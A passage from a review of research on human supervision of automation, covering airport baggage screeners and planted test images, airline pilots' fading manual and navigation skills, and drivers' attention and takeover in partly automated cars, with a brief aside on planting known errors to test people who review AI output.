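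When targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts.

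*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a different explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from scores alone. Suppose the screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms daydreams through a fifth of the bags and lets them all pass. The rates fall to 64% and 8%, so d′ drops from 2.1 to about 1.8 and the criterion rises from 0.22 to 0.52. Inattention would look partly like lost skill and partly like reluctance to report a target, although the screener's eyesight, knowledge and threshold had not changed.

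According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the approach also worked on newly trained airport screeners, who checked five sets of bags. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set. Detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

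Threat image projection spreads its targets out. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works as well as bunching them together. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The extra displays either came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered among the ordinary ones, with a T in every extra display. The improvement did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

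In the next experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. Eye movements recorded in a further experiment suggest why. With planted targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people inspected no more of the display. They looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

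Searching for letters, as the students did, is a very different task from looking for bombs, and in Wolfe's earlier work planted guns and knives did help people find guns and knives they had not seen before. Still, an airport that plants mostly familiar pistols may be training its screeners to look for those. This matters because people are especially bad at detecting the rarest items, as *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* showed with millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening.

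Feedback may have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every trial, probably because most of the messages confirmed that no target was present. Airport software gives no message when a screener correctly passes an ordinary bag, so the effect may be weaker in airports.

Planting test images changes how screeners behave, so the scores measure the performance of screeners who expect to be tested. Buser and colleagues' covert tests took place at an airport that was using planted images, so the results do not show how the same screeners would have performed without planted images.

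### Artificial and familiar images

Screeners sometimes recognise a test because it looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artifacts, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had at least one of these faults. In some images a bomb appeared to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In others it lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray.

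To find out how much this inflates scores, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the images to 83 other screeners, mixed with harmless ones. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but impossible positions made no significant difference. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on test images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag distorted the scores much more. Detection was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out the simplest, nearly empty bags, which a terrorist would be unlikely to choose.

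Screeners may also learn to recognize the test images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 images of only about 250 objects, each shown from four angles. Over four years, an average screener would have seen each object about five times, even if the two libraries shared no objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Average hit rates rose during the study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. They suggest replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

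Telling screeners whether a test image is present creates another risk. A screener who has only ever seen bombs as test images may take a message that no test image is present to mean that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real objects help correct that impression.

### Training that adapts to the screener

Screeners also practise away from the checkpoint. Schwaninger and Wales describe X-Ray Tutor, a training program that gets harder as each person's detection improves. Weapons are harder to detect when they are at an unusual angle, when other objects cover them, or when the bag is cluttered. Hofer and Schwaninger report that people differ widely in how well they cope with these conditions, and that the differences seem to reflect fairly stable visual abilities. Practice probably improves knowledge of what weapons look like in an X-ray more than it improves these abilities.

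Scores inside a program like this are a poor measure of progress, because the hit rate stays level if the images get harder as quickly as the screener improves. The assisted steering score likewise stayed level when the machine withdrew its help. Evaluations of X-Ray Tutor avoided this problem by using a separate test with fixed difficulty. Some gave the test before training and again after three and six months of practice, at about 20 minutes a week. Screeners improved strongly at detecting guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items.

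That is good evidence for regular practice, and it comes from testing people without the training program's help. It is weaker evidence for adapting the practice to the individual, because trained screeners saw many more X-ray images than untrained ones and might have gained as much from the same images in a fixed order. To isolate the benefit of adaptation, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same practice time and image library, and let the program adjust the difficulty for only one of them.

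An airport would find it difficult to use planted images to decide what each screener should practise, because each screener sees few images of any one type. Guns made up at most 15% of the libraries that Buser and colleagues describe, so an average screener would see about 50 planted guns in half a year. With 50 images of all kinds, reliability was only about 0.43. If a program assigned extra gun practice based on such a score, the low score would often be due to chance.

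### Planting errors in a machine's output

The screeners in these studies mostly did the searching themselves. Newer machines can search for explosives automatically and mark suspicious areas, so the screener partly supervises the detector. CASRA (2021), a Swiss centre for security research, has investigated how cabin baggage screeners work with such detectors.

Planted images could test this kind of supervision, but only if the airport controls which ones the detector marks. Suppose the detector marks 90 of 100 planted bombs and the screener acts on every mark. If the screener also finds 8 of the 10 unmarked bombs, the joint score is 98%. If the screener's own detection falls by half, to 4 of the 10, the joint score is still 94%. To see the decline, the airport has to score the unmarked bombs separately. Showing comparable screeners the same images with the detector off would then help show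 whether the bombs were missed because of automation bias or because they were hard to see.

An employer could do the same with people who check an AI system's output, by inserting known errors, recording which ones the reviewers catch, and removing those they miss before anyone relies on the work. The employer would also have to record how often reviewers reject correct output, or it could mistake a growing reluctance to reject output for declining skill. The airport figures suggest this would take a lot of reviewing. There, 100 planted images gave only a rough ranking of screeners, and at one planted error in 50 items, a reviewer would have to check 5,000 items to meet 100 errors.

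Planting errors also takes effort that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

The hardest part may be choosing which errors to plant. An airport can photograph real weapons, but an employer who uses an AI system's past mistakes has only those that somebody noticed. Reviewers could score well on these and still miss kinds of mistake that nobody has caught yet.

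## Airline pilots: which flying skills fade

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers watching an autopilot do it. This brings them closer to going months without practising their task, which neither the airport screeners nor the people in the laboratory cockpits did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to the government audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*.

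In the classic experiment on forgetting how to fly, which did not involve automation, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, stopped them flying altogether, and tested them after four months. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and work the controls. They had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

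Airline pilots have no such break from flying. Many can switch the automation off now and then to practise, and standard procedure requires them to check its work, for example by confirming on a chart that a new course is correct. Casner and colleagues studied whether this is enough to maintain both kinds of skill.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The study's participants were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average. The 747-400 has several layers of automation. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates how to steer the aircraft and displays commands that a pilot can follow by hand. The flight management computer stores the route, shows the aircraft's position on a map and moves on to each new waypoint. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments and warns of faults.

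The researchers removed these layers in turn. First the autopilot flew, then the pilots steered by hand, following the flight director, and finally they flew on "raw data", with neither. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two practised on raw data. The copilot, who was working with the experimenters, carried out any task the pilot delegated but never pointed out a problem.

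Hand flying held up fairly well. During the approach to the runway, nobody strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. On raw data, two pilots left the glide path and one drifted off the runway's centreline, and they quickly recognised the error and broke off the landing. The clearest weakness appeared in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (Casner and colleagues state this comparison the wrong way round in their text, but their table is clear.)

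The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight management computer. They had to tune each radio beacon and work out their position from a chart, a method all had trained in but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, 15 reached it, and all kept to their assigned speeds. But four failed to make a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, typically by at least two or three nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum altitude, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and only one pilot made none of these errors.

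Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots had not forgotten the equipment, since they could operate the beacons. The serious errors came when pilots failed to look back at the chart, determine where they were and decide what to do next, work that the flight management computer normally does for them.

The researchers then secretly disabled the alerting system and made three instruments or sets of instruments fail.

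| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, unlike the people in the laboratory cockpits who missed most of the failures, but they had trouble responding. The copilot's altimeter still worked, yet five pilots never checked it, and all five flew off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed down so much that the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Fourteen lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at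 least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others, perhaps because such training repeats a few familiar faults.

### Wandering thoughts and lost skill

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more broadly, or about something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts took up 20.0% of the time when the autopilot was flying, 11.7% when pilots followed the flight director by hand, and 6.9% when they flew on raw data.

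Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). They did not make more errors in hand flying.

Casner and colleagues attribute this to what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Pilots keep exercising their cognitive skills while the computer flies if they follow the flight, working out where the aircraft is and what should come next, rather than thinking about something else. Hand control suffers less because well-learned movements survive long disuse. If this is right, supervising a machine attentively is a form of practice, and cognitive skills fade mainly in people who have stopped paying attention. The explanation would also fit Bainbridge's argument that people keep working knowledge by using it.

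The correlations allow other explanations. The pilots reported their thoughts during one day in a simulator, which may not reflect their habits over years of airline flying. Someone who daydreamed during the navigation exercise might have missed a descent because they were distracted, even if their skill was intact. Distraction is a less plausible explanation for the stall-warning results, since few people daydream while the control column is shaking. But weaker pilots might differ from stronger ones in many ways that affect both attention and performance. The estimates are also rough, because there were only 16 pilots. A measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

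A larger problem is that Casner and colleagues had neither earlier scores for these pilots nor a comparison group who had kept navigating by radio beacon, so some of those who misjudged their position might have made the same mistake at age 25. The encouraging result for hand flying is uncertain for the same reason. A pilot who once held speed to within 2 knots and now holds it to within 8 has lost much precision but would still get a perfect score in this experiment.

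The experiment also cannot show which skill had declined more, because a 10-knot speed error and a three-mile position error have no common scale. The evidence that cognitive skills fade faster comes mainly from Mengelkoch and other researchers who tested people after a known period without practice. Casner and colleagues add that experienced airline pilots have the weaknesses one would expect if their cognitive skills were also fading faster.

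### Finer measurements of hand control

Researchers who measured hand flying more precisely found clearer signs of skill loss. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline, all of whom had just passed their licence check. They flew a simulated approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but notably weaker than the rest.

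The number of approaches the pilots had flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from 0 to 10, predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand that month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). Pilots who had spent more of their careers in older, less automated aircraft made smaller control movements during the missed approach, but they kept no closer to the intended speed or path. Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures and found twelve significant links with recent practice, compared with the four or so that chance alone would have produced.

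These results also come from only one point in time. Pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and confident, capable ones may choose to do it more. Ebbatson proposed following the same pilots as they moved from manual to highly automated aircraft, which would separate the effect of practice from that of pilots' existing confidence and ability.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tried to avoid another bias, which is that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer. The airline chose nearly all of the 57 participants at random and scheduled the test as part of their work. The study compared two extreme groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and had left flight school almost 25 years earlier. The first officers had averaged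 16.6 landings and had left flight school less than five years earlier. On an approach flown by hand on raw data, 7 of the 27 captains went outside the limits that apply in licence tests, compared with 2 of the 30 first officers.

The captains were also 20 years older on average than the first officers and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had focused more on decision-making, while the first officers had practised hand flying. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

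*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. The fleets differ in how often their pilots land, but they also use different aircraft, which could contribute to the gap. However, *Stirring the Pot*, which uses the same four groups to study how pilots move the control stick, reports that fine control was related to recent practice especially within long-haul fleets, a pattern that differences between aircraft would not easily explain.

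These findings conflict less with Casner's than they first appear to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as an approach needle reaching the end of its scale, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck measured small deviations throughout the approach. Ebbatson's pilots also had a harder task, with an engine out. When Casner's pilots flew the missed approach by hand on raw data, which was hard, their speed control slipped too. Ebbatson found that speed control was the skill most closely tied to recent practice. Casner's sample was unlikely to show an effect of practice on raw-data flying, because only two of the 16 pilots did any. Casner and colleagues accept that hand-flying skills get rusty, citing the journal version of Ebbatson's work, *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (2010).

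Together, the studies suggest that pilots who rarely fly by hand can usually still control the aircraft, but less precisely and with less spare capacity for an emergency. They may struggle more when they also have to work out where they are or which instrument is wrong.

Pilots are not reliable judges of how much skill they have lost. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five basic manoeuvres, although they believed they were still highly skilled at flying on instruments. Ebbatson's pilots were more pessimistic, and 77% thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse.

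### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice in the tubes that measure airspeed had made the readings unreliable while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected and one of the two copilots took over.

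He moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The left-hand display showed the correct airspeed again after 29 seconds, but he kept pulling the nose up. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot referred to it. The recording ended less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators, quoted in the magazine *Flying*, wrote that the crew had been "completely surprised" and had suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

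The crew were surprised, misunderstood what was happening and handled the aircraft poorly. Their handling created a second emergency before they had understood the first. We cannot conclude from the accident that either copilot had lost a skill, because there are no earlier scores to compare. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. In Casner's study, 15 of the 16 pilots triggered a stall warning when given the same kind of fault, even though almost all of them identified the fault.

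The other copilot, who was monitoring, had flown the outward leg to Rio himself because he needed recent experience to keep his qualification valid. Before that flight, he had not landed an A330 since 9 March. The flight met the requirement only days before the accident, but it did not prepare him for this emergency.

### Counting practice and testing skill

Recency rules specify how recently a pilot must have flown, but they don't measure how well. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly in visual conditions, provided they carry no passengers. For flying on instruments, the limit is six months. The shorter limit makes sense given Mengelkoch's findings on cognitive skills. But airline pilots are rarely inactive, and they can fly hundreds of hours a year without once navigating by radio beacon.

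Licence checks do test skill, in a simulator, but only against a minimum. The weaker pilots in Ebbatson's study had not failed theirs.

A working paper for the 2019 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, proposed that a new panel on training and licensing examine "automation dependency" and recommend ways to maintain manual skills (ICAO, 2019). An ICAO working group later found that many pilots relied too much on automated systems and lacked basic hand-flying skills, and that training and guidance had not kept up with the technology (Massy-Beresford and Broderick, *ICAO Study*). The subject was still among the 13 items on the panel's active work programme in April 2026 (Straume, 2026, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*).

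In November 2022, the FAA issued guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about manual flying on normal flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, EASA says the FAA's guidance allows for extensive manual flying on them, and argues that airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise safely. It encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on normal flights, taking account of weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. These recommendations are not mandatory, because EASA decided that the safety concern did not justify a binding directive. European airlines' policies still range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

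EASA's bulletin is mainly about handling the aircraft, the skill Casner's pilots had kept best. A pilot who flies an approach by hand gets no practice in navigation if the computer is still following the route. Casner and colleagues suggest practising the cognitive skills separately, on the aircraft, in regular training or on computer-based simulators. They also suggest teaching pilots to monitor automation more actively, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. Haslbeck and Hoermann propose moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying. None of these researchers tested whether adjusting practice to each pilot's scores works better than giving everyone the same amount.

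Aircraft record how precisely pilots fly, and EASA advises airlines to use these recordings to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks and to adapt their training. But the recordings can also discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at about two dozen airlines, some of whom commented that pilots avoid flying by hand for fear that the monitoring system will flag their deviations. Nearly a third of the airlines said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. The sample is small, but the fear is understandable, because pilots can avoid being flagged for such deviations by leaving the autopilot on. The airline then can't tell from the recordings whether they can still fly without it.

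## Drivers of partly automated cars

Level 2 automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for the car. The driver must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes, even when it gives no warning of them. With Level 3 automation, the driver may read or work but must take over when the system signals. An airline crew whose autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude usually has minutes to work out what is wrong, but a driver may have three seconds and has probably never been taught to supervise a machine.

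Takeover time is the time a driver needs to resume control. It covers noticing that something is wrong, understanding that the car will not deal with it, and starting to steer or brake. If a car travelling at 100 km/h is 100 metres from a stationary obstacle, a driver who brakes hard after one second stops about 24 metres short of it. Braking equally hard after 2.5 seconds, the driver hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

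Designers of Level 3 systems try to give drivers more time to take over. Mercedes-Benz limited its first system to 60 km/h on certain stretches of motorway so that it could request a takeover 10 seconds ahead, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). The paper cites a review of 129 experiments that measured how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation. Drivers probably take longer to take over from Level 2 automation, where they may have to notice the failure without any request.

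### Looking at an obstacle and still hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers who watch the road will act in time. On a test track, 106 Volvo employees each spent 30 minutes in a car that steered itself and followed another car almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

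The first 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group.

For the other 76 drivers, it did not brake, but it warned them if they looked away too long. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about the car's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car could not detect some obstacles in the road. Half of those 60 also got reminders to hold the wheel.

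The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers were looking ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first group. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Among the 60 with the most training, 9 of the 30 who were reminded to hold the wheel crashed, as did 7 of the 30 who were not. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from holding the wheel.

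All five drivers who crashed after reading the manual had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. One had been about to steer but expected the car to go round the bag. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. These drivers had the information they needed about the road but wrongly predicted that the car would act on it, so a reminder to look at the road could not have helped them.

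Wrong expectations may not explain every crash. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 6 glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Some drivers who were looking ahead said they had not noticed the obstacle until the other car swerved, so they may have looked without taking it in. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had done nothing could cite trust as the reason. A few thought hitting the target in a controlled test would probably be harmless.

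Victor and colleagues had no group that drove by hand, so they could not tell how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. A later simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), compared driving by hand with automated driving. With automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. Automation did not consistently change how soon they first looked at the hazard, which supports the view that the delay comes after looking.

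The cockpit experiments left open whether telling people about a machine's failures can replace direct experience of them, and these results also bear on that question. In the group that read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Neither that experience nor the explicit training given to the next group prevented crashes. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving can build enough trust to override what people learned in a classroom.

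### A month with the same car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study drivers over a longer period. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a trial of Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Drivers seldom do this in manual driving, so 12 times as often may still be a small share of the time.

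A later month-long study of Pilot Assist recorded 29 drivers in three groups. The drivers were much more likely to check a phone, eat or do something similar with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two groups did this more in the second two weeks than in the first two. The third did it often from the start, so growing familiarity cannot be the only cause.

Drivers also learn how the monitoring works. Green Car Reports describes a study in which 14 people who had never used Autopilot or anything similar drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Autopilot did not detect the driver's hands, it showed a reminder, which escalated if the driver did not respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. If the escalation figure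 is also per mile, the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71%.

The drivers were spending more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once the reminder stopped. They had learned how long they could wait before responding to a reminder and how little they had to do. A carmaker that looked only at escalations might mistakenly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

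Drivers may get a reminder even when they are paying attention. In about half the cases, Quartz reports, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. According to Teslarati, Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour but that better safeguards are needed. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed what drivers learn from the reminders, saying that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

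Fourteen people are too few to estimate the size of these changes precisely. The researchers measured attention but not driving skill, so their results cannot show whether a month of automation made anyone worse at driving without it.

### What a driver monitor measures

Driver monitoring is a kind of adaptive automation, because the car responds to the driver's behaviour. Some systems sense small forces on the steering wheel, and others follow the driver's eyes with a camera. Victor and colleagues used several levels of warning in their last experiment. The car showed a silent message when a driver had been looking mostly away from the road for more than 17 seconds. It added a sound after a single glance away of 3.4 seconds, and after one of 15 seconds it gave a more urgent sound and a message that the automation was off.

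Drivers can learn any fixed threshold. With these settings, a driver could look at a phone for three seconds at a time without triggering the sound, although the total time spent looking away would eventually trigger a warning. A sensor in the wheel is easier to satisfy, because a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* had lost use of the system a few times after forgetting "to do the nudging". Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

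Even a perfect eye tracker could not detect a driver's mistaken expectation of what the car can do. A 2020 European patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle*, proposes a way to estimate the risk that a driver expects more of the car than it can do, but the application is not evidence that the method works. Airports can safely test screeners by inserting pictures of bombs into X-ray images, but a direct test of drivers is hard to arrange on the road because leaving obstacles such as rubbish bags on a motorway would be dangerous.

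These monitors do not measure driving skill either. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence on whether automation erodes driving skill, though some Tesla drivers told interviewers that they felt uneasy or scared when they returned to an ordinary car. The researchers also describe a 1958 experiment in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and tried again after one or two years. The participants were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes, which is far longer than a driver has to respond to an obstacle.

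*NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reported in January 2023 that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had agreed with a suggestion that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, should not have to see reminders about the wheel. This plan would resemble fading, but it would depend on distance travelled rather than a test of the driver. The month-long studies give reason to expect that experienced users pay less attention, so they may need the reminders more.

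A car can also respond to distraction by doing more of the driving. In the simulator experiment *Adaptive automation*, people drove by hand, and the automation engaged when they looked at a screen. The drives lasted about six minutes, with no other traffic, and participants earned a reward for doing well on the screen task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether ordinary drivers would look away more once they learned that the automation would engage when they did.

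None of these studies compared reminders triggered by a driver's behaviour with reminders on a fixed schedule, so they don't show how much the adaptation itself contributes. Drivers seem willing to accept such systems. In IIHS's owner survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most owners who had received reminders found them helpful, but a slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been locked out of their system found that irritating.

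### A paid monitor in Tempe

Supervising the car may be harder for private motorists than for someone paid to do it. Uber employed operators to sit in its experimental self-driving cars and intervene when necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was designed not to use emergency braking in such a situation and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She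 looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

At 45 mph, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard could have stopped in roughly half that distance, but the operator had only one second, or about 20 metres. People may not see a pedestrian at night as early as a car's sensors do, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

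The operator made a different mistake from Victor's drivers. The NTSB ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors, and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The term fits because the system was still under development, and everyone involved should have expected it to fail.

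The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. A camera in the car filmed her, but the NTSB found Uber's oversight of its operators ineffective and its measures against complacency inadequate.

### Recalls and investigations up to late 2026

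Regulators have since pressed carmakers to improve their monitoring. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had on US roads, to make sure that drivers using Autopilot pay attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported on a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether the regulator had tested the monitoring with the camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The videos suggest that some drivers can get past the safeguards, but they don't show how many do.

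The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is also investigating how FSD drives. In October 2025, it opened an inquiry into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated another inquiry, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that FSD may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. A missing warning matters for takeover time because the driver has to notice the failure without help.

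Crash reports are hard to interpret. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In one of these crashes, in June 2026, a car reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. A month later, the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described further cases from federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

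Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven. Ford's customers have driven a billion hands-free miles in five years, according to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. To judge safety, researchers would need crash rates for those miles and for manual driving on similar roads. In April 2026, the NTSB said that hands-free systems do not improve safety, according to Claims Journal.

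Carmakers are adding to what the driver has to supervise. In *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, Levin describes a new version of Ford's BlueCruise that will handle motorway interchanges and merges while the driver supervises.

### Sharing the wheel or handing it back

Some researchers think the problem is making drivers supervise at all. With traded control, the driver and the car take turns, and the car steers until the driver takes over. With haptic shared control, a form of shared autonomy, a motor gently turns the wheel towards the car's calculated path, and the driver can follow or resist this force without switching the system off. De Winter and colleagues present the dispute over these two approaches as a debate among themselves.

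Abbink argues that the driver and the car should share control as long as the driver is responsible for failures. A driver who constantly feels what the automation is doing can notice its limits early and is already steering when it fails. Abbink cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those using traded control ran off it.

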